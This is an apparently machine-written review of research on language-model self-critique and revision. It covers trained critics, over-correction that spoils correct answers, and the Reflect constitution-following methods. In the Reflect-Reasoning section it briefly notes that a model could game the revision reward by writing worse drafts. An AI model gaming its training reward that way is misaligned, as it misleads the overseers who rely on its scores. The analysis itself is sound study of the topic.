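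The version with raw test feedback is a better baseline because it gives the reviser the same kind of outside information without the analysis. It started from the same skill and also had three rounds, but by the end it completed 33 tasks, two fewer than at the start. The full system completed 20 more. The reviser did much better when the system worked out what had caused the failure and what to leave alone, as well as showing it the failed checks. Some of that gap must come from selection, since saving the best version would have left the raw-feedback method at about 35.

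With the diagnosis in place, the system completed 52 tasks even when GPT-5.5 could rewrite the skill without restrictions. The content of the diagnosis therefore seems to matter far more than rules about how to make the edit.

In 11 tasks, the critique recorded what to preserve. Most critiques list only faults, so the reviser isn't told which parts of the draft are already right. The small Qwen revisers that damaged correct parts of a draft while following a sound critique might have done better with a list of what to keep.

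This configuration makes no separate model call for the diagnosis. The experiment therefore compares ways of preparing evidence for a reviser, and has no separate critique step that could be included or left out.

### Critics rewarded for the revision

All of these experiments start from someone's idea of a good critique, whether that means specific, relevant or complete. Another approach is to let the revisions decide, as with the trained critics in the later summarisation results. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* describes how this works:

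1. A model writes a draft.
2. The critic writes four critiques of it.
3. The model that wrote the draft revises it five times from each critique.
4. A judge model compares each revision with the draft, twice, with the order reversed the second time.
5. The critique's reward is the average result, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

For 8,000 drafts, this comes to 32,000 critiques, 160,000 revisions and 320,000 judgements per critic. The judge never rates the critique itself, so a polished critique gets no credit if the reviser can't use it.

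Training then changes how likely the critic is to write each critique. If U is a critique's reward, the target for its new probability, relative to its old one, is

log(new / old) = U/β − log Z,

where Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the critiques of that draft. The constant β controls how far the critic may move from its starting point. With an invented β of 0.5, suppose four critiques earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The target for the best one is 1.43 times its old probability. The two in the middle drop slightly, to 0.96 times, and the worst falls to 0.64 times.

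Adding the same amount to all four rewards would change nothing, because Z would rise to match. So the critic learns only from the differences between rewards, even when a draft is so weak that any revision beats it and all its critiques earn high rewards.

The test includes direct revision, although the training signal does not. The researchers also trained a second set of critics in the more usual way, by having a judge model compare pairs of critiques and favour the better one. The table covers dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. Its scores are win rates over the draft, as in the summarisation results. Direct revision scored 72.6.

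| Critic | Untrained | Trained on which critique looks better | Trained on the revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

On average, the untrained critics did about two points worse than direct revision. Critics trained to write better-looking critiques did only 0.7 points better than direct revision. Critics trained on the revisions did 8.4 points better. Their advantage was largest in question answering, at 13.1 points, and smallest in code, at 6.7.

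These gains are unlikely to come from learning one judge's quirks, since a Qwen model supplied the rewards and GPT-4 judged the test. They also don't require large critics, since none has more than 13 billion parameters. But as with the summaries alone, the scores don't measure self-critique, and the critics received training that the direct revisers didn't.

The results also cast doubt on judging critiques by reading them. With Llama-3-8B, training the critic on the judge's preferences taught it to write critiques that a judge would prefer, but the revisions got worse, and the score fell from 75.8 to 72.9.

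## Tasks where asking for a critique makes the answer worse

Asking a model to find faults in its answer implies that the answer has some. In one example from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, GPT-3.5 was asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. Its draft gave the correct answer, $75. When prompted to review this answer and "find problems" with it, the model said it had miscalculated Terry's spending. When then prompted to improve the answer based on those problems, it replaced $75 with a wrong answer.

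The same prompts improved the answer to a problem about party bags for 16 guests, a quarter of whom won't come. The draft had allowed for the absent guests twice and arrived at $18. When asked to find problems, the model found this error and corrected the total to $24. The average effect of asking for a critique therefore depends on how many drafts are already correct and on how the model revises correct and incorrect ones.

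### Counting repairs and damage

Let g be the share of drafts that are good. Four rates then determine what happens:

- Detection: the critique identifies the fault in a bad draft.
- Repair: the reviser fixes a fault that the critique has identified.
- False alarm: the critique reports a fault in a good draft.
- Damage: the reviser turns a good draft into a bad one after a false alarm.

Net change = (1 − g) × detection × repair − g × false alarm × damage

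As an invented example, suppose a model detects the problem in 50% of bad drafts and repairs 60% of those. Suppose it also raises a false alarm on 20% of good drafts and damages 50% of those. Each bad draft then has a 30% chance of repair, and each good draft has a 10% chance of damage.

| Good drafts | Gained from repairs | Lost to damage | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 points | 6 points | +6 points |
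| 75% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points | 0 |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 9.5 points | −8 points |

The critic and reviser are equally good in every row. The same procedure can therefore help on hard questions or with a weak model but do harm on easy questions or with a strong model. A strong model probably raises fewer false alarms too, but it has to raise far fewer to break even. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that, to break even, a reviser must be 3 times as likely to repair a bad draft as to damage a good one when 75% of drafts are good, and 19 times as likely when 95% are. At 95%, even a reviser that repairs every bad draft makes the answers worse overall if it spoils more than about 5% of the good ones.

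In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a study from Nokia Bell Labs, Llama-3.1-70B answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ test and then reconsidered each answer. It changed 35.0% of its wrong answers and 5.4% of its right ones, so it could clearly tell them apart. But 2,921 of its first answers were right, so it spoiled more answers (159) than it corrected (122), and accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

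Zhang's default instruction is to double-check the reasoning, and it doesn't require a written critique. A second look can evidently lower accuracy even without a critique, so direct revision has its own rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones.

The critique gain therefore also depends on the share of drafts that are already right. In the earlier invented example, critiqued revision fixed more wrong answers than direct revision but spoiled more right ones, and the two did equally well when 60% of drafts were right. The critique gain would be +3.75 points if 30% of drafts were right and −4.4 points if 95% were.

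More rounds don't solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* shows that if the chances of repair and damage stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches a limit equal to the chance of repair divided by the sum of the two chances. With the rates in the table, that limit is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, so a model that starts at 60% improves towards 75%, while one that starts at 95% gets worse until it nears the same level.

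### The experiments that made researchers doubt self-correction

The yogurt problem comes from experiments that researchers at Google DeepMind ran in 2023. The models answered a question, wrote feedback on the answer, and answered again with the feedback in view. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

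| Model | GSM8K, draft | GSM8K, revised once | CommonSenseQA, draft | CommonSenseQA, revised once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% |

All eight scores fell. GPT-4's score on GSM8K may have fallen partly because so many of its drafts were already right. That can't explain Llama-2's drop, which was the largest on that test even though over a third of its drafts were wrong. On 200 questions, Llama-2 must have changed at least 37 of its 124 right answers to wrong ones. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 did so badly on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options are often loosely relevant to the question, and asking the model to reconsider may push it towards one of them.

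GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 191 right answers to 183, but we can't tell from the totals whether the model missed real errors in its critiques or invented new ones. Reitich points out that it could have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17.

*CRITIQUELLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) found a much smaller loss on a broader set of tasks. ChatGPT revised its own answers to questions from AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark, using critiques from several models. GPT-4 then graded the drafts and revisions out of 10 against a reference answer.

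| Task | Draft | Revised from ChatGPT's own critique | Revised from GPT-4's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 6.385 | 6.300 | 6.545 |
| Logical reasoning | 5.318 | 5.045 | 4.455 |
| Mathematics | 6.160 | 5.760 | 6.200 |
| Writing | 7.154 | 6.885 | 7.077 |
| Professional knowledge | 5.824 | 6.353 | 6.588 |

The overall loss from ChatGPT's self-critique is tiny. The averages are consistent with a test of 200 answers, in which case the revisions lost 17 points in total, and another run could easily reverse that. The differences between tasks are larger. ChatGPT's critiques improved its answers on professional knowledge but worsened those on mathematics. Even GPT-4's critiques, which helped overall, lowered ChatGPT's score on logical reasoning by 0.86 points. Ke and colleagues examined the failures of a third critic, which they had trained, and found that it had misjudged the reasoning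 in the answers.

Neither experiment included direct revision, so the same models might have spoiled just as many answers without writing a critique.

### What later studies found

*MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, gives more direct evidence of false alarms. Five models that don't reason at length before answering revised their own answers, making 342 worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model had criticised something that wasn't a mistake. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, as expected if easy questions have more correct drafts to spoil.

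Newer models often do better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on logic, reasoning and word games. Averaged over the models, revised answers beat first answers on every benchmark. Gains were largest on SAT, where a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solving such a formula can be very hard, but checking a solution only requires substituting the values. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

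The same model behaved very differently on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Only 11% of its first answers to the multiple-choice questions were right. After a written critique, it changed over three-quarters of those to wrong answers (8.5% of all answers), but it also corrected 11% of all answers. Its accuracy rose to 13.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant gain. A model can lose most of its correct answers and still improve overall if it had very few to begin with.

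These results mean that the 2023 title is no longer true of language models in general, and in the mathematics ablation described earlier, the critique itself improved results. But Stav and colleagues compare revisions only with first answers, and on SAT the model revised without a separate critique. Their results show that newer models can revise well, but don't show that the models need to write a critique to do so.

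Losses are also still common. Among the 29 open models Zhang tested, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Some of the gains in that study look doubtful too. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, but it started at 17.4%, whereas an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 85.3% on the same test in the distillation experiment. Many of the first answers may have been cut short or written in a format the grading program couldn't read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that this kind of format repair can be mistaken for self-correction in small and medium-sized models.

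### Critiquing a plan for a simple database query

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes an IBM system that turns a written request into a data-processing program. The system drafts a plan, which a model critiques and the system revises until the critique contains nothing worse than a minor fault or the system reaches a limit on rounds. The system then writes the code, which it can repair if it fails.

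Khurana tested the parts of this system on 100 database questions, using DeepSeek-3.2. The tables had only 10 to 50 rows, and most questions needed a single query.

| Code repairs allowed | Tasks passed with critique | Tasks passed without critique |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61 | 68 |
| 0 | 59 | 64 |

Switching the critique off raised the pass rate by 7 points in one setting and 5 in the other. It also cut the average time per task from 357 seconds to 133 in the version with three repairs. (Khurana's discussion describes switching off both critique and repair as a loss of 3 points, but in these results it is a gain of 3, from 61 to 64.)

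Khurana attributes the damage to the critic flagging unlikely problems, such as a filter that might return no rows, which led the system to rewrite sound plans to guard against them. The damage was greatest on questions that compared or ranked records, where a small change to a filter can change the answer. The loop may have made this worse, because a system that revises whenever the critic flags a problem, and then runs the critic again, gives the critic several chances to wrongly flag a good plan.

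With 100 tasks, though, chance could produce much of the 7-point gap between the runs with and without critique. If those runs had used separate samples of tasks, the gap would have a standard error of about 6.7 points and a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +20. They used the same tasks, which removes some of that uncertainty. In three other runs of the full system, the same model passed 60, 60 and 64 tasks, so two identical runs might typically differ by about 3. The 7-point gap is larger than that, and the version without code repair also shows a gap in the same direction, but this evidence is only suggestive.

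The version without the critique also didn't revise its plan, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the critique from the effect of revising. A version that reread and rewrote its plan without a critique might have done as badly as the one with a critique. Khurana still expects critique to help on complex tasks with several stages, but this ablation didn't test any.

### When the model has to rewrite working code

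In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) report damage far too large to attribute to chance. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, a benchmark that runs each program against tests. The model's first answers passed on 156. A second prompt asked it to check for errors and always present a final function. In another version, they removed the requirement to rewrite.

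| Second prompt | Faulty programs fixed, of 8 | Working programs broken, of 156 | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95.1% |
| Check, then always rewrite | 4 | 51 | 66.5% |
| Check, with no forced rewrite | 2 | 0 | 96.3% |

Forcing a rewrite fixed two more programs but broke 51 more. The small gain from optional revision may be due to chance, since a separate run with one ordinary prompt and no second call also scored 96.3%.

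The paper describes no separate critique step, and the model checks and answers in the same response. It may have written some criticism there, since the forced responses averaged 807 tokens and the first answers 452, but Prajapati and Mohite don't report what the extra text contained. Both prompts asked for a check, so the 30-point gap between them mostly measures the effect of forcing a rewrite. To measure the effect of a critique as well, they would have needed two more prompts that asked for a written critique, one forcing a rewrite and one leaving it optional.

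The forced prompt did little harm in mathematics. On 500 GSM8K problems, it fixed five answers and spoiled one. The second response averaged only 39 tokens, which suggests that the model usually confirmed its first result. The instruction to "always provide the final answer" is riskier in coding tasks, where the model has to reproduce a whole function and can introduce an error in any line, than in mathematics, where it only has to repeat a number.

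Prajapati and Mohite recommend self-refinement when first answers are under 85% accurate and advise against it above 90%. Their own results show why no single threshold fits every prompt. With the forced prompt, the model fixed half its faulty programs and broke about a third of its working ones. At those rates, revision would start to lose ground once about 60% of drafts were good. With the optional prompt it broke nothing, so revision would have been safe at any level of accuracy. (Both estimates are rough, because the model had only eight faulty programs to fix.)

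Extra text in the prompt can make revisions worse. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them without extra material and 100 when the prompt also contained a "helper artifact" written by another model, with the task, program, reviser and core instruction unchanged. This resembles adding a critique to direct revision, although the artifact wasn't a self-written critique of the program. Because every program already worked, the experiment couldn't show whether the same material would have helped repair broken ones.

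### Wording that lets the model keep its draft

Neutral wording in a prompt can make it easier for a model to leave its draft alone, but it evidently doesn't ensure a neutral critique, and its effects are unpredictable. The 2023 reasoning experiments compared three feedback requests. The first told the model that its answer could be correct or incorrect and asked for any serious problems. The second asked it to determine whether the answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems. The third asked it to verify the answer and explain. After one round, Llama-2 scored 43.5%, 46.5% and 58.0% on GSM8K with these requests, compared with 62.0% for its drafts. On CommonSenseQA the order reversed, with scores of 37.5%, 26.0% and 24.0%.

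Zhang gave eleven models the same first answers to BoolQ questions with five different instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered accuracy on average. The loss was smallest with a neutral instruction to change the answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Pushing harder for a change increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

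Some models change almost every draft even when they are allowed to keep it. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved. A developer can measure how often a model changes its draft without knowing which drafts are good, and a rate this high suggests that the model isn't revising selectively.

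A separate gate, rather than the reviser, can determine which answers get revised. Zhang trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised them all and 86.0% when it revised only those the gate selected. But on the causal-inference test, the gate left Qwen3-Coder-30B's score at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every gate was tested on questions it hadn't seen. Prajapati and Mohite's first gate failed because it searched for signs of doubt such as "might be", which also appear in code comments, and so it sent all 164 programs for rewriting.

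### Why harmlessness is more forgiving

The yogurt problem has one right answer, so any change to a correct total makes it wrong. The wifi request has many acceptable answers, since a model can refuse briefly or at length and can cite privacy or the law. If a critic wrongly objects to one refusal, the reviser will probably write another, and a preference model for harmlessness may score the two about the same.

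Harmful drafts may also be easier to recognise than reasoning errors. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* limits its negative conclusion to reasoning, on the grounds that language models can judge whether a response is inappropriate but may struggle to find errors in their own reasoning. Good drafts were also presumably scarce in *Constitutional AI*, where the prompts were attempts to provoke harmful responses.

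Suppose, again with invented values, that only 10% of drafts are harmless, detection is 0.5, repair is 0.9 and damage is 0.05. Even if the critic raises a false alarm about every harmless draft, the formula gives a net change of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 × 0.05, or +40 points. The false alarms reduce the gain by half a point.

How much a critique's false alarms matter depends on both the prompts and the score. Most requests to an ordinary assistant aren't attempts to provoke harm, and most drafts would need no repair. A false alarm about a sound medical answer might lead the reviser to remove the dose that the user asked for. The answer would still count as harmless, but it would get a lower score if helpfulness were included. Such false alarms may partly explain why helpfulness fell in the revisions by Bai and colleagues.

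## What a critique adds when the principles are already in the prompt

In *Constitutional AI*, the model wrote each draft without any principles in its prompt, so a revision could be better simply because the prompt now included one.

Developers usually put the rules they want an assistant to follow in the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The model can still break those rules. For these developers, a critique is worth adding only if it corrects such failures better than a second attempt without a critique.

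### A fuller first prompt reversed the gain

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* tests for this problem on CommonGen-Hard, a writing task in which the text has to include every concept on a list. Madaan and colleagues had reported a large gain from self-refinement on it. The Google DeepMind researchers argued that the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. They moved this information into the first prompt, then applied the original self-refinement prompts.

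| First prompt | Draft | After self-refinement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0 | 67.0 | +23.0 |
| Original, apparently run again | 53.0 | 61.1 | +8.1 |
| Fuller | 81.8 | 75.1 | −6.7 |

In the second run, self-refinement added 8.1 points and took seven model calls. The fuller prompt raised the draft's score by 28.8 points with a single call. Refining that draft lowered its score, but it still finished 14 points above the refined draft from the original prompt.

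The researchers explain such losses by arguing that a well-trained model's first response to a good prompt should already be its best. Feedback then acts as an extra prompt that may lead the model away from that answer. The argument is too strong as a general rule, since newer models improve some answers on a second attempt. It is more convincing when the feedback only repeats what the first prompt should have said.

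This experiment has no direct revision either, so the feedback may not have caused the loss.

### Why the critique gain could go either way

A draft written with the principle in the prompt should have fewer faults, which leaves less for a critique to correct. But the model made the remaining faults despite having the principle in its prompt, so giving it the same principle again and having it revise without a critique may not fix them.

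The earlier formula for critique gain assumed that every draft had a fault. If only a share q of drafts have one, the gain becomes q · m · n · f − d, where d is now the share of all drafts that the critique spoils. Suppose the critique identifies 80% of the faults that direct revision would miss (n = 0.8) and the reviser always fixes those (f = 1). These values and the others below are invented.

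| First prompt | Drafts with a fault (q) | Faults direct revision misses (m) | Gain before damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the principle | 80% | 5% | 3.2 points |
| With the principle | 10% | 50% | 4.0 points |

In this example, putting the principle in the first prompt removes most of the faults, yet the critique becomes slightly more useful. The critique would lose that advantage if it spoiled 4% of the drafts, which is more likely when 90% of them have no faults.

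In Yang and colleagues' meeting-planning results, even a tiny critic beat direct revision, which suggests that a critique can help when the principles are already in the prompt. Requirements such as Ronald's 75 minutes are part of the task, so the model presumably had them when it wrote its draft. However, a critic can check a meeting's length by arithmetic, and it can't check a principle about respect or humour that way.

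### Reflect puts the whole constitution first

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, tested principle-guided revision with every principle already in the first prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reads the constitution and the user's message, with an instruction to follow all the principles, and writes a draft.
2. The same model scores its draft from 1 to 5 on each principle, without giving reasons.
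3. If any score is below 3, the model receives the constitution, the draft and the scores. It then writes some reasoning, a critique and a revision in one response. Otherwise, the user gets the draft.

The scores act as a gate. The method can repeat the last two steps, but the experiments ran them only once.

The researchers chose principles that the models' developers had not trained them to follow. One constitution has 12 principles, including using gentle humour, offering a postcolonial critique and considering the consequences for seven generations. The other has 10, including mentioning major events in U.S. history and favouring local businesses. For each constitution, the researchers drew 500 prompts from a dataset built to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4.1 scored the results from 1 to 5 on each principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

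| Model | 12 principles, draft | 12 principles, Reflect | 10 principles, draft | 10 principles, Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 7.72% | 3.45% | 10.36% | 2.00% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.30% | 13.26% | 16.86% | 6.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.02% | 2.92% | 13.84% | 7.66% |

Claude Haiku's drafts broke an average of 5.7 of the 12 principles, and its final answers broke an average of 1.6. All six reductions are statistically significant. The model had the same constitution when it wrote the draft, so missing instructions can't explain the reductions.

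In the same paper, GPT-4.1-Mini averaged 1.68 out of 5 on the 12 principles without the constitution in its prompt. With the constitution, its drafts averaged 4.55, and Reflect raised this to 4.65. If the two tests used similar prompts, measuring Reflect's gain from the uninstructed drafts would have made it look like almost 3 points, even though about 97% of that would have come from telling the model the rules.

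The constitution also accounts for a small loss of accuracy. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.8% when it also had to follow the 12 principles. Its accuracy was still 85.8% with the full method.

### A critique or a second reminder

Bell and colleagues write in *Reflect* that putting the critique before the revision is "crucial to ensure effectiveness and transparency", but neither their main experiments nor their appendices include direct revision. The violation rates therefore don't show what the critique contributed.

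Repeating the principles might account for much of the improvement. Mistral-7B is a small model, yet its drafts broke far fewer of the 12 principles than Claude Haiku's did. Claude Haiku may have been able to add poetry and humour to its answers but not followed those instructions when it replied to a harmful request. If so, repeating them might have been enough.

The scores make the critique even less necessary, because they already show which principles need attention. In one example, a user asks for ways to cause psychological harm through online trolling. GPT-4.1-Mini declines in its draft and recommends kindness, then scores the draft 1 for gentle humour and 2 for stating its confidence. The critique repeats that the answer needs humour and a statement of confidence. The revision compares a troll to a dinner guest who juggles knives, and adds that the effects of harassment vary. A reviser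 with only the two low scores could probably have made the same changes.

Mistral-7B's critique was more useful to the reviser in a conversation about getting a child to do chores. The draft had scored 1 for U.S. history. Before the model rewrote the answer, the critique suggested adding the Great Depression, a quotation from John F. Kennedy and the Underground Railroad, and the revision used two of these. A parent might not want the Underground Railroad in a chore checklist, but the judge scored only whether answers followed the principles.

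That focus can hide serious damage. In a third example, a student asks for more ways to take notes. Claude Haiku's draft explains how to divide a page for the Cornell method and how to lay out an outline or a mind map. It scores 2 for local resources, and the critique recommends adding some while keeping the "strong educational content". The revision follows the principle about local resources, but it removes nearly all the instructions and refers the student to the campus learning centre, the library and the tutoring centre.

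Bell and colleagues suspect that the judge prefers answers that mention each principle explicitly, even where following the principle doesn't require this. A critique that lists the neglected principles by name could easily lead to such an answer, so the judge may also favour critiqued revisions for this superficial reason.

To check the judge, the researchers asked 50 people to rate answers on the same scale. On whether an answer broke a principle, the judge agreed with people in 81% of cases for one constitution and 89% for the other, about as often as people agreed with one another. This is reassuring, but if violations were as rare in these answers as in most of the experiment, raters could agree often just by finding none.

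The researchers could easily add a direct-revision test by keeping the drafts, the constitution and the scores, and removing the reasoning and the critique from the final response. They would need to remove both because the reasoning also discusses what is wrong with the draft. A second version without the scores would show how much the scores help by identifying the principles the draft neglected.

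### The smallest model gained most

The researchers also compared three sizes of GPT-4.1 on the 12 principles. The last column shows the fraction by which Reflect reduced the gap to a perfect score.

| Model | Draft | Reflect | Gain | Share of the distance to 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.854 | 4.927 | 0.073 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 4.554 | 4.652 | 0.098 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 4.096 | 4.606 | 0.510 | 56% |

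GPT-4.1-Nano, the smallest model, gained seven times as many points as the largest. But the largest had little room to improve, and both gained similar shares of the points still available to them. The middle model gained the smallest share, so the results don't show a steady decline with size. GPT-4.1 judged its own answers in this test, which may have raised its scores. Because these are gains from revision, they are weak evidence about whether a larger model needs the critique.

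### What the extra tokens buy

Bell and colleagues compared the cost of Reflect with that of a version of Self-Refine they had adapted to use a constitution. The adapted method has no initial gate, so it writes a critique of every draft, then scores and revises the draft, and can repeat the cycle. They tested both methods on GPT-4.1-Mini with the 12 unusual principles and with a simpler constitution under which the model should be helpful, honest and harmless.

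| Constitution | Procedure | Tokens per answer | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 unusual principles | Draft only | 742 | 7.717% |
| | Reflect | 3,717 | 3.450% |
| | Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 1.838% |
| | Self-Refine, all cycles | 20,744 | 1.400% |
| Helpful, honest, harmless | Draft only | 159 | 0.267% |
| | Reflect | 591 | 0.200% |
| | Self-Refine, one cycle | 4,502 | 0.600% |
| | Self-Refine, all cycles | 9,267 | 0.533% |

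On the unusual principles, one cycle of Self-Refine left about half as many violations as Reflect, at about twice the cost. The researchers understate this advantage when they call the two methods' violation rates comparable.

With the 12 principles, Reflect used about 5,800 extra tokens per violation removed, and one cycle of Self-Refine used about 9,300. Later Self-Refine cycles used about 256,000 for each further violation removed. On the simpler constitution, Reflect used about 215,000 per violation removed, because the drafts contained almost no violations.

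On that constitution, a cycle of Self-Refine more than doubled the violation rate, from 0.267% to 0.600%. This looks like the over-correction seen in reasoning and coding tasks. The critique prompt may have encouraged it, since the model had to begin with the words "Problems identified", and the scoring prompt included a warning that most good answers deserve only 6 or 7 points out of 9. But if the test used 500 prompts, as the main experiments did, the rates correspond to only 4 and 9 violations in 1,500 checks, a difference that chance could explain.

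A developer can also avoid revising every answer by training a model on revised ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-Mini on 1,664 of Reflect's revised answers. Without any constitution in the prompt, its average score on the 12 principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60. However, they didn't train a second model on the unrevised drafts. Drafts written with the constitution in the prompt had already averaged 4.55 in the main test, so training on unrevised drafts might have worked nearly as well.

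### Training a model to critique its own draft

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), Bell, Zhang and colleagues trained five open models to carry out the whole procedure in one response. Each model reads a constitution in the system prompt, writes a draft, briefly assesses it and decides whether to keep or revise it. If it decides to revise, it writes a critique and then a final answer. They wanted the models to learn a way of applying principles that would also work for principles absent from the training data.

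In the first phase, the model learned by imitation. For each training prompt, the researchers drew 8 to 15 principles from a pool of 125, and the model wrote a draft. GPT-4.1 then wrote the assessment, the decision and, where needed, the critique and revision. The researchers selected examples so that two-thirds contained a revision, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce the full sequence.

The second phase used reinforcement learning. The model wrote four complete responses to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A judge model supplied most of the scores.

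| What the reward measures | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| The draft compared with the untrained model's draft | −1 to 1 | 0.2 |
| The revision compared with the model's own draft | −0.3 to 1 | 0.2 |
| Whether both the draft and the revision win | 0 or 2 | 0.2 |
| Rank of the final answer among the four | −1 to 1 | 0.2 |
| Length beyond 512 tokens | −1 to 0 | 0.1 |

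The comparison with the untrained model's draft matters because a model could otherwise make its revisions look good by writing worse drafts.

These rewards strongly favour revising. Let p be the probability that a revision beats the draft, and leave ties, ranking and length aside. Keeping the draft earns nothing from the revision reward, while revising earns p − 0.3(1 − p) on average, which is positive whenever p is above 23%. If the draft has already beaten the untrained model's, a successful revision also earns the bonus of 2. Revising then pays whenever p is above 9%. (For Mistral-7B, the researchers set the penalty for a failed revision to zero.)

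Training accordingly removed almost all of the gate's effect. Across the four models for which the paper reports rates, the trained versions revised 96.7% of their drafts, compared with 57.2% for the prompted version of Reflect. Qwen-3.8-27B's rate rose from 21% to 100%.

A revision that beats the draft also gets the same reward whether the model used the critique or ignored it.

### Win rates over prompting

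Bell and colleagues tested the trained models on 16 principles kept out of training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which of two answers followed the principles better, and a tie counted as half a win. The trained models won between 82.5% and 94.7% of comparisons with the same models given only a system prompt. They won between 66.8% and 86.9% of comparisons with prompted Reflect.

Both phases of training seem to have helped. With Tulu-3-8B, the model that improved most, imitation alone gave a win rate of 78.2% over system prompting, and reinforcement learning raised it to 94.7%. The win rate was still 89.2% when the untrained Tulu model acted as the judge during reinforcement learning, so the second phase didn't depend on a stronger judge.

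None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the critique. The model with only a system prompt neither revises nor receives the training, and prompted Reflect also writes critiques. The paper also compares its method with a model trained by the *Constitutional AI* procedure, but that model learned from revisions written after a critique. Like the first paper, this one doesn't test revision without a critique, even in its appendices.

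To check whether the trained models won only because they revised more often, the researchers repeated the comparison with prompted Reflect, using only the prompts where both had revised. The table also gives the average lengths of the critiques and revisions in tokens, where the paper reports them.

| Model | Win rate, all prompts | Win rate, both revised | Critique length, prompted → trained | Revision length, prompted → trained |
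|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8% | 55.0% | 276 → 275 | 318 → 381 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5% | 58.6% | – | – |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2% | 64.6% | 488 → 137 | 655 → 1,297 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0% | 76.9% | 107 → 329 | 327 → 466 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9% | 82.9% | 339 → 234 | 205 → 278 |

Much of the advantage for Qwen and the two Olmo models comes from revising more often. After accounting for this, the remaining lead for both Olmo models is small enough that it could be due to chance. Mistral and Tulu keep almost all of their advantage, so training must have improved something besides the decision to revise.

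That improvement may not have come from better critiques. Training also changed the drafts and the revisions, and the control compares the final answers as a whole. Qwen's critiques became almost three-quarters shorter, while its revisions doubled in length. A longer answer has more room to address a dozen principles, and a judge may prefer it even when told to ignore length.

All five trained models gave final answers about twice as long as those from prompted Reflect. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where both had revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than the other. Tulu still won 75.8% of these and Mistral 73.1%, while Olmo-3-7B won 45.2%. Qwen and the larger Olmo model each had only about ten such cases, too few to test. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the results for Tulu and Mistral, but it could still plausibly explain Qwen's.

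### The judge is least reliable on close comparisons

To check these results, 162 people compared samples of the answers. On the held-out principles, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the majority of these annotators in 96.6% of comparisons between the trained model and system prompting, but in only 60.7% (±17.9 points) of comparisons between the trained model and prompted Reflect. People also found the comparisons with prompted Reflect harder, and matched the majority view of the other annotators 65.6% of the time.

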